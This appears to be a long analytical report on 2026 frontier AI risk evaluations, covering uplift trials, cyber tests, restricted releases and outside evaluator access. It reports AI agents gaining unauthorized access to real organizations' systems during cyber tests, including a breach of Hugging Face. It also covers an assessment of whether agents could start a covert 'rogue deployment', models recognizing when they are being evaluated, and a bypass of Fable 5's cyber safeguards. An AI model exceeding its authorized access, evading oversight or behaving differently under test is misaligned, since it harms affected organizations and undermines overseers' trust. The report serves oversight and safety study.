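The Future of Life Institute states in its Summer 2026 index that no company conducts uplift trials for the flagship models the institute selected. One reviewer called this "a big threat vector". But the institute's evidence sheet for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lists preliminary results from a laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories.

The two statements are compatible because that trial tested an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Panoplia is the former name of Active Site. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a randomized laboratory trial of novices with an internet-only control group, funded by the Frontier Model Forum. This is almost certainly the trial that Hong and colleagues later published, so it should not count as separate evidence.

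Google gave no figures from the trial but cited it among its reasons for concluding that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach its threshold for biological and chemical weapons. The trial only weakly supports that conclusion. Participants could switch freely between three companies' models, so the results cannot show how much Gemini helped. Gemini 3 Pro was also more capable than the version they used, so it might help a lot even if the earlier version helped little.

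The institute graded Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.7, for which Anthropic ran no uplift trial. The institute's statement is therefore accurate about the models it chose, but it could lead readers to think Anthropic had stopped running such trials. Anthropic had run two on the previous version, Opus 4.6, and had reported trial results for the more capable Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview gives experts limited help, Opus 4.7 probably gives them no more. Inferring a weaker model's limits from a stronger model's results is safer than the reverse.

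The criticism applies more fully to the other companies. The institute found no mention of a randomized uplift trial by OpenAI since its report on GPT-5, and none for the flagship models of Meta, xAI, Mistral or the three Chinese companies. Google's study of whether Gemini 3.1 Pro could change people's beliefs found odds ratios of up to 3.6 compared with material not produced by AI. That study measured the effect on the people a manipulator would target rather than whether the model makes someone a better manipulator, so it is not an uplift trial in the usual sense.

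### How quickly a result goes out of date

Four new frontier models came out during Active Site's trial, according to an essay by a researcher who helped run it (METR, 2026). Participants received GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before, so the results mostly reflect models from the first half of 2025. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by December 2026 the data were more than 15 months old.

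The best models' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test have risen considerably since mid-2025, but they can't reliably predict laboratory success, because the trial showed that the two are only loosely connected. Forecasts have not been a reliable guide either. Before the trial, the median forecast in a survey by Parry and colleagues was that 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%. After learning the results, the forecasters expected 7% of an AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

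People may also get better at using the models. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of an experiment is often the easiest way to ask what went wrong. But people who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so practice alone may not make much difference.

The control group's results should stay useful for longer. Before the trial, experts disagreed widely about what novices could do in a laboratory with only the internet. Researchers now know that about half can learn to grow cells in eight weeks and that very few can complete the whole sequence. They can use those figures to choose the size of the next trial and judge whether a new model has made a difference.

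### The case for harder trials

Active Site's trial had both limitations that Ho and Berg had warned about: a fully equipped laboratory and a short timescale. Participants also worked on separate, partly simplified tasks, so the trial could not show how much AI would help someone find a site, buy equipment and connect every step.

Both laboratory trials also tested only novices. METR argues that researchers should start piloting trials with teams of experts, since some of the worst scenarios involve specialists designing new weapons. Such trials would be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, and scoring an original design is much harder than checking whether someone followed an established procedure.

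Cost is the weakest objection to these trials. According to METR, Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to develop the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model is cheap once the participants are in place, and several companies could split the cost. Experienced staff are scarcer than money, and the trial took four people more than a year. A trial large enough to detect a doubling from a low success rate would cost more, but researchers could use fewer participants if they scored each step or gave people longer to finish.

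Delay is a more serious objection. A company often has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and a laboratory trial takes months. METR therefore proposes, much as Ho and Berg do, running trials about twice a year, and using the results to check whether the quicker tests are still reliable. The company would release a model in the meantime and tighten its safeguards if a later trial found a problem. This works only if the company can still change the safeguards and the risk is tolerable while it waits. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot take them back, so it would need the evidence before release.

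The **hazards** of running a trial limit what it can test. A realistic trial gives participants practice in skills that could help them make a weapon, and its published findings could show attackers which steps AI makes easier. Active Site used a harmless virus and asked its advisory board to assess the risks of publication. Researchers could also have trusted staff carry out the most sensitive steps, or split a project so that no participant learns all of it. For new kinds of weapon, however, a full test would require someone to design one, which the safeguards are supposed to prevent. Researchers would have to use harmless design problems and argue that success on them carries over to weapons.

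Companies also need to prepare for a trial that finds a large effect. METR points out that the classifiers used to screen for weapons questions probably took teams of engineers months to build, so a company that waited for the result would be unprotected while it built them. It recommends that companies develop safeguards early and decide beforehand which results would require using them.

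## Cyber tests compared with performance on real systems

Researchers can test cyber abilities more directly than biological ones. Nobody can safely check whether a model's design for a new pathogen works, but a tester can have a model try to break into real software on an isolated machine. The tester can then report any flaw to the software's maker. Companies still relied on puzzles for a long time, and the best models now solve nearly all of them. Published test scores played little part in two of the biggest cyber decisions of 2026, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview and the US order against Claude Fable 5.

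### The main kinds of test

Companies and outside testers mostly use four kinds of cyber test.

| Kind of test | What the model does | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag puzzles | Finds a hidden piece of text by exploiting a weakness that someone built into a small program or website | Choosing a target, linking many steps together, and defenders |
| Reproducing known vulnerabilities | Receives a description of a real flaw that has since been fixed, and shows that it can trigger the flaw | Finding the flaw in the first place, and using it for anything |
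| Simulated company networks, or cyber ranges | Works through a chain of machines toward a goal | Usually defenders, and the size and clutter of a real network |
| Open-ended work on real software | Looks for new flaws in current products with no planted weakness | The organization that would be using and guarding the product |

The lack of defenders matters because an attacker on a real network has to avoid notice. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did not penalize models on its early ranges for actions that would have set off alarms, so it could not say whether a model that succeeded on them could attack a well-defended system. Tests also miss the effect of scale, because each has one target, while a criminal can try thousands and needs only a few of them to be weak.

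The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that puzzle scores from different companies are hard to compare because each company gives its model different tools. Published solutions may also have been in the models' training data. Only two of the public cyber evaluations in the report's partial list involved an uplift trial, both from Meta in 2024. This gap is striking because most companies' cyber thresholds concern how much a model helps people.

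### How models outgrew the tests

Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of the Cybench puzzles, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview both solved 100%, according to hugobowne's *Section 3*, a set of notes on Anthropic's model report. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports that Anthropic tried to reduce some of Opus 4.7's cyber abilities during training. The lower score is weak evidence that this worked, because Anthropic used only 35 puzzles to test Mythos Preview, and on a test of that size the difference is one or two puzzles. Cybench also could not distinguish Opus 4.6, which was on general sale, from Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell.

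OpenAI's puzzle scores rose just as fast, from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. AISI's expert-level tasks still showed differences between the leading models in spring 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average pass rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7. The gap between the top two is within the margin of error, but Opus 4.7 is clearly behind Mythos Preview.

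AISI also tracks the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. It measures length by how long a task would take a human expert, which it estimates using timed attempts for over a third of the tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put this length at 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months.

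At that faster rate, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take nearly two years. Within about eight months of Sonnet 4.5's release, Mythos Preview completed all of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. There are only six such tasks, so the comparison is rough. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a task length.

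The tests on simulated networks stayed difficult for only a little longer. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small corporate network, and "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. A later version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in three of ten. By the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing "The Last Ones" on average.

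Models can also get high scores by taking shortcuts. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A shortcut that relies on a flaw in the test software would not work on a real network, so testers have to read what the model did as well as count its successes.

### Results from autumn 2026

The security company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber test, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular planted no weaknesses in the systems, and some challenges required the model to find a flaw that nobody knew about. The table gives average success rates.

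| Irregular's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Long attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks, network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks, evasion | 51% | 52% |

The models score near the maximum on the short tasks on network attacks and software flaws, but their scores on real systems could still rise a lot. Irregular's difficulty labels are predictions, and not very accurate ones, since both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones.

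Evasion barely improved, and a model that is much better at breaking in but no better at avoiding notice would gain less against a company with alert staff than most of these scores indicate. Some of Irregular's test conditions were also easier than those of a real attack. For example, Astra ran its own code through a flaw in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off a protective layer that an attacker would normally also have to get past.

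In December 2026, AISI published results from a much harder range called Zero Energy. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with stronger security than the earlier ranges and no deliberately planted attack path. AISI spent five months building it and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

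GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Given only a goal, the models ran experiments and built tools to reach it, behavior AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of the network's security features. The network had automated protection but nobody to respond to alerts, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and, unusually for a network today, used no cloud services.

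Other test conditions may lead the results to understate what models can do. AISI believes that better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results, and it calls them "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. Results on Zero Energy may be a fairly good measure of the danger to a company with weak security and no one monitoring its systems.

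### From scores to thresholds

Companies draw very different conclusions from cyber results.

| Company | Cyber threshold | Recent outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets | GPT-5.5 reached it |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general instruction | GPT-6 Astra reached it |
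| Google DeepMind, alert level | Early warning, set below the capability threshold | Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at "severe scale" | Gemini 3.1 Pro did not reach it |
| Anthropic | No formal threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic judged each model separately |

As of January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum included Anthropic in its list of members' cyber thresholds, quoting a description of models that could greatly enhance or automate destructive attacks. But in its May 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic kept cyber tests separate from the evaluations under its policy, which covered chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment. thezvi had already remarked in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Anthropic still did not list cyber among its main risk dimensions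 "despite Mythos".

Google DeepMind's alert level is meant to give the company time to prepare before a model reaches the danger threshold. This works only if models improve slowly enough between the two. OpenAI's score on Irregular's easy challenges more than quadrupled between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so a company could pass both levels with a single release.

OpenAI's Critical threshold anticipated a decision the company later made. According to qiaeru (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key*, OpenAI defined the threshold in 2025 and kept GPT-6 Astra's most advanced abilities from the public when the model came out in September 2026.

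But the published evidence for the rating was mixed at the time. OpenAI's definition requires success against hardened targets, and Irregular found that Astra could not break into fully hardened ones. Zero Energy later gave stronger support for the rating because the models, given only a goal, worked out new techniques against a hardened network. Both results can be right because testers mean different things by "hardened". The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the industry has not agreed on what counts as state-of-the-art security, or on how much evidence is needed to show that a model has crossed a cyber threshold.

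### Mythos Preview and its restricted release

In spring 2026, Anthropic announced that it had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system. It did not put the model on general sale. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to a group of organizations, including Amazon Web Services, so that they could find and fix flaws first. The company also published a 244-page model report, its first for a model that customers could not buy, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

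No published threshold required this, and Mythos Preview scored the same on Cybench as a model already on sale. It was the first model to complete AISI's range, "The Last Ones", which did point to the danger. But the flaws it found in real software were much more direct evidence, because outsiders could confirm each one and the software's maker could judge how serious it was.

Anthropic's decision shows that a company can act cautiously without a rule. But a competitor with the same evidence could have released its model, and outsiders would have had no written commitment to hold it to. Anthropic could have turned its decision into a rule for later models by stating, for example, how many critical flaws a model would have to find in well-maintained software to trigger a restricted release.

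### The US order against Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with classifiers that block most cyber work. The week before, President Trump had signed an order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

On June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to keep both models from every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it turned the models off for everyone.

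Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not publish the order. Most of what is publicly known about the government's reasons therefore comes from Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way past the safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

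That is good evidence that Amazon's particular results were harmless, but weaker evidence that the bypass was, because someone might have obtained more with the same method and a harder request. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only routine defensive work, and that the US government's AI testers agreed its safeguards were very strong. The Center for AI Safety argued that if people could easily get around Fable's safeguards, the risks might be large enough to prompt government intervention in any other industry.

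Capability thresholds could not have settled this dispute, because Anthropic and the government both accepted that the underlying model was dangerous. They disagreed about how large a safeguard failure was tolerable, and neither had published a limit. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic warned that the safeguards would be vulnerable to narrow bypasses. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, it argued that recalling models over such bypasses would halt nearly all new releases. It later admitted that the industry had no agreed way to rate the severity of bypasses and that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act".

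Anthropic has since proposed such a rating with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it unlocks, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily others could find the method. Amazon's finding would probably score low on the first measure. Anthropic drafted the criteria after a dispute in which it had a large stake, so independent testers should have a say in how to apply them.

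The government lifted the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that stops the reported method more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Officials had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

### What attackers have done

State-backed hackers were using AI well before these decisions. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations. According to Knutsson's *Chinese hackers turned AI tools into an automated attack machine*, investigators estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, but it sometimes invented credentials, and only a few of the attacks succeeded.

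Four months earlier, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4 did not have dangerous cyber abilities. The campaign does not refute that conclusion, because a few breaches are far from a catastrophe, but it exposes a gap in the thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum notes that most frameworks focus on amateurs and generally do not discuss highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, who could do the most harm.

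Criminals and spies used AI more widely in 2026 through ARTEX, a free tool intended for authorized security testing. It has no AI model of its own and connects to models from many companies. In November the FBI warned that attackers had used it worldwide since at least August and some had gained privileged access to a network in under three hours.

Most of these attacks seem to fail. One campaign tried to reach more than 2,250 customer environments through a backup service, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that investigators found at least 162 of them compromised, or about 7%. A Chinese espionage group used ARTEX against more than 200 organizations and compromised at least nine. Both counts of compromised victims are minimums, since some victims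 may not know they were compromised.

Attackers can do great harm at these low success rates. South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organizations. The attackers mostly used ARTEX and stole about 8.2 million records. Poor evasion scores are also less reassuring than they seem. ARTEX is noisy enough to set off alarms, but it often moves too fast for defenders to coordinate a response.

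Most of the models used in these attacks were not under the strictest safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports the FBI's finding that attackers using ARTEX favored DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, which had no noticeable guardrails against requests framed as security testing. DeepSeek publishes no cyber tests of its own. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that a long run on AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

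At those prices, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the cost of one with Claude. A threshold based on the hardest target a model can defeat would not account for this danger. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open how to treat a little help to many novices, which may cause more total harm than a lot of help to one expert.

Misuse thresholds also do not cover models that attack without being asked to. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents AISI was testing took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. AISI later investigated why Mythos 5 had attempted an attack through a software supplier. It also found that GPT-6 Astra acted similarly in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

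### What defenders gain

A company that finds a flaw in its own software can fix it for every user, while an attacker has to keep finding new flaws. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, AI systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and correctly fixed 43, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. Far better models have come out since. Anthropic argues that AI will eventually favor defenders because it can also help programmers write software with fewer flaws.

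The benefit depends on how quickly organizations install the fixes. Haigh advises them to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, and to disconnect old systems they cannot monitor or update. Many hospitals and local governments would struggle to do either. The Frontier Model Forum warns that advanced defensive AI may reach only well-funded organizations, and that small ones may not pass the vetting for restricted models. Safeguards can also hinder defenders, as Fable 5's stricter classifier did.

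Restricted releases give defenders a head start, but probably a short one. In summer 2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, open models would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that the gap does not predict how soon open models will repeat a jump as large as Mythos Preview's, so defenders may have had longer to fix the flaws that Mythos Preview found.

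## What outside evaluators with access can check

AISI tested OpenAI's models on Zero Energy with safeguards turned off, which ordinary customers cannot do. Other outsiders have gone further and examined unreleased models, the work of the staff who build them, and internal records. They found that Anthropic had publicly understated how much AI was speeding up its research. While preparing records for them, Anthropic discovered a security incident it had missed. But companies choose their evaluators, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public version of one major report.

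### Who gets access, and on what terms

| Arrangement | What evaluators see | Who pays | Redaction and delay | Negative findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British and US government institutes, before release | Early versions and release candidates | Their governments | Terms vary and are mostly private | AISI has published several |
| Contracted testers | Mainly the model | Often the company | Contracts can require consent to publish confidential information | Some testers need approval |
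| METR's Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | The best internal models at four companies, and private information about their use | METR's donors | Companies could redact private information or withdraw | No company could veto the report |
| METR staff at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | METR's donors | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Anthropic has no veto |
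| OpenAI's four assessors, from November 2026 | Selected models, code, training data, monitoring systems and staff | METR's donors for its part; unclear for the other three | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | Assessors publish their own findings |

**Government institutes.** The UK government says AISI tests leading models before and after release and helps companies strengthen their safeguards. AISI has also run joint tests with its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a survey answer published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI wrote that outside assessors, including both institutes, received early versions of o3 as well as the final release candidates.

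The institutes are publicly funded, so they do not depend on the companies' money, but they still need the companies' cooperation to get early access to a model. OpenAI wrote that it includes outsiders' findings in its model reports "where possible and relevant", which leaves it considerable discretion over what to include. CAISI published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, but it did not need DeepSeek's permission to test them because anyone can download them. AISI has published unfavorable findings about Mythos 5 even though it needs the cooperation of the model's developer, Anthropic.

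**Contracted testers.** OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4. For GPT-5, the testers examined whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks. They used their own methods, but their freedom to publish depends on their contracts. One contract seen by Reuters could bar a tester from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes testers as short of time and money because new models arrive quickly and the computing needed to test them is expensive.

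METR runs on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free computing credit and access to models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

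No company had the right to approve the report, but each could leave the project before agreeing to the release of its private information. A company with something alarming to hide could have left without the public learning that it had taken part. METR also acknowledges that, to preserve its relationships, it contested relatively few redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also says it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not consider central. The report is therefore better evidence about the industry as a whole than about which company is safest.

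Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

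Anthropic gives METR more rights than its other evaluators. It is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and SecureBio in the lowest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. A favorable report from that tier is weaker evidence, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavorable one. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after its current review.

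ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each firm will do. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will run two assessments, on alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will act more as a supplier than an auditor, because its analysis of what happens inside models during training is mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

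Apollo has published the most about its terms, which thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes at length. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The confirmation requirement could still keep a worried employee's account out of the reports, since doubts are hard to verify independently.

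In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators access like an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessment teams and can choose which staff they interview. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed. thezvi agrees that the terms fall short of Altman's promise but welcomes them because OpenAI accepted them voluntarily.

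### What access has revealed

The clearest finding about the quality of a company's risk assessment concerns automated AI research. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of 2. A private version of the report, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. Using the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

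Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its central estimate, but it hid how close the estimate was to 2 and how uncertain the company was. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

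METR also spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on an index of general capability (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Someone looking only at released models could have argued that Mythos was a single jump and the pace had otherwise stayed the same, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

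METR believes that AI caused most of the acceleration. This is less certain than the trend, partly because the faster progress might apply only to well-specified tasks. Staff using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, but that average comes from informal polls and interviews, and people often misjudge their own productivity.

In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, Anthropic found a set that its search had missed. That set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

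Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An outsider reading the July announcement could not have known that the search behind it was incomplete. This check did not depend on METR's analysis, because Anthropic had to work out which records existed before it could hand them over.

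METR studied whether AI agents working inside four companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Few outsiders could assess this danger. METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

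Access can also be too brief for a thorough investigation. After OpenAI's models breached the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, researchers from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They spent six days there over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They had so much to read that they relied heavily on AI agents, and Mother Jones reports that the agents' analysis was sometimes wrong or overconfident.

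### The dispute over redaction

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that the redactions mattered, and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. But it said the public must rely on its judgment "more than we consider ideal".

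Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a road map" for speeding up, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. Anthropic also says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information could help malicious actors.

McCandlish's argument for secrecy is persuasive for research methods but weaker for the size of the acceleration. Knowing that Anthropic might already have sped up its research by more than a factor of 2 would teach a competitor little about how to do the same, but it could change how a regulator viewed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic also had a commercial reason for secrecy, in addition to the safety reason, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

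Companies also fear that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. The Indian Express reported that the two sides in the negotiations discussed having employees observe evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at the same time. The first measure could discourage staff from speaking candidly, and the second would make it harder to compare companies. METR has proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access. A public letter signed by more than 200 researchers also calls for protection from retaliation.

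As recently as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people familiar with the talks. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Both companies later agreed to terms that give at least some evaluators control of their findings.

Formal rights may not be enough, because evaluators want companies to invite them back. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report on the Hugging Face breach in response to OpenAI's comments. They said the redactions had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, but acknowledged having worried about discouraging companies from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. A government institute could help by reading the unredacted report and stating publicly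 whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusions. McCaslin and colleagues suggested the same approach for sensitive details of biology tests.

### Testing a model is different from auditing a company's tests

An outside tester with access to Larch, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, could ask it new virology questions and might find a danger that Larch's developer missed. An auditor would instead examine the developer's own test, including its prompts, transcripts and grading, and might discover, for example, that the developer had marked refusals as wrong answers.

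Several companies in the Summer 2026 index had outsiders test their models, but the Future of Life Institute found none that had commissioned an audit of this kind.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closest to such an audit. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the evaluators read a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of their questions. METR published both its original review and an update describing the changes it expected Anthropic to make, so readers could see how the criticism had affected the report. But a review of this kind mainly examines the company's reasoning. To check the scores, an auditor would also need to sample raw transcripts and regrade them.

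SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August report, and Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests directly. These projects could start to fill the gap. But an audit of one set of tests would not show that the others are sound, and audits would be most valuable for the tests a company relies on when deciding whether to release a model.

### Testing after a model is already in use

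Outside testing before a public release can still come too late to address the risks of a company using the model internally. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 was already in broad use inside the company when outsiders finished testing it. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before that use begins.

A model inside a company can write code, run experiments and use internal systems, so it could cause damage before any customer uses it. A thief could also steal its weights. Testing carries risks too. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face during a safety test.

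METR wants to assess whole companies at regular intervals instead of waiting for each release. These assessments can cover models that the public cannot yet use, as METR's work at Anthropic did. But even a regular assessment can miss a model that enters internal use just after the evaluators leave. Evaluators who stay at the company are more likely to catch it, provided the company tells them when it starts using a new model.

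### Models that suspect a test

Models increasingly recognize tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

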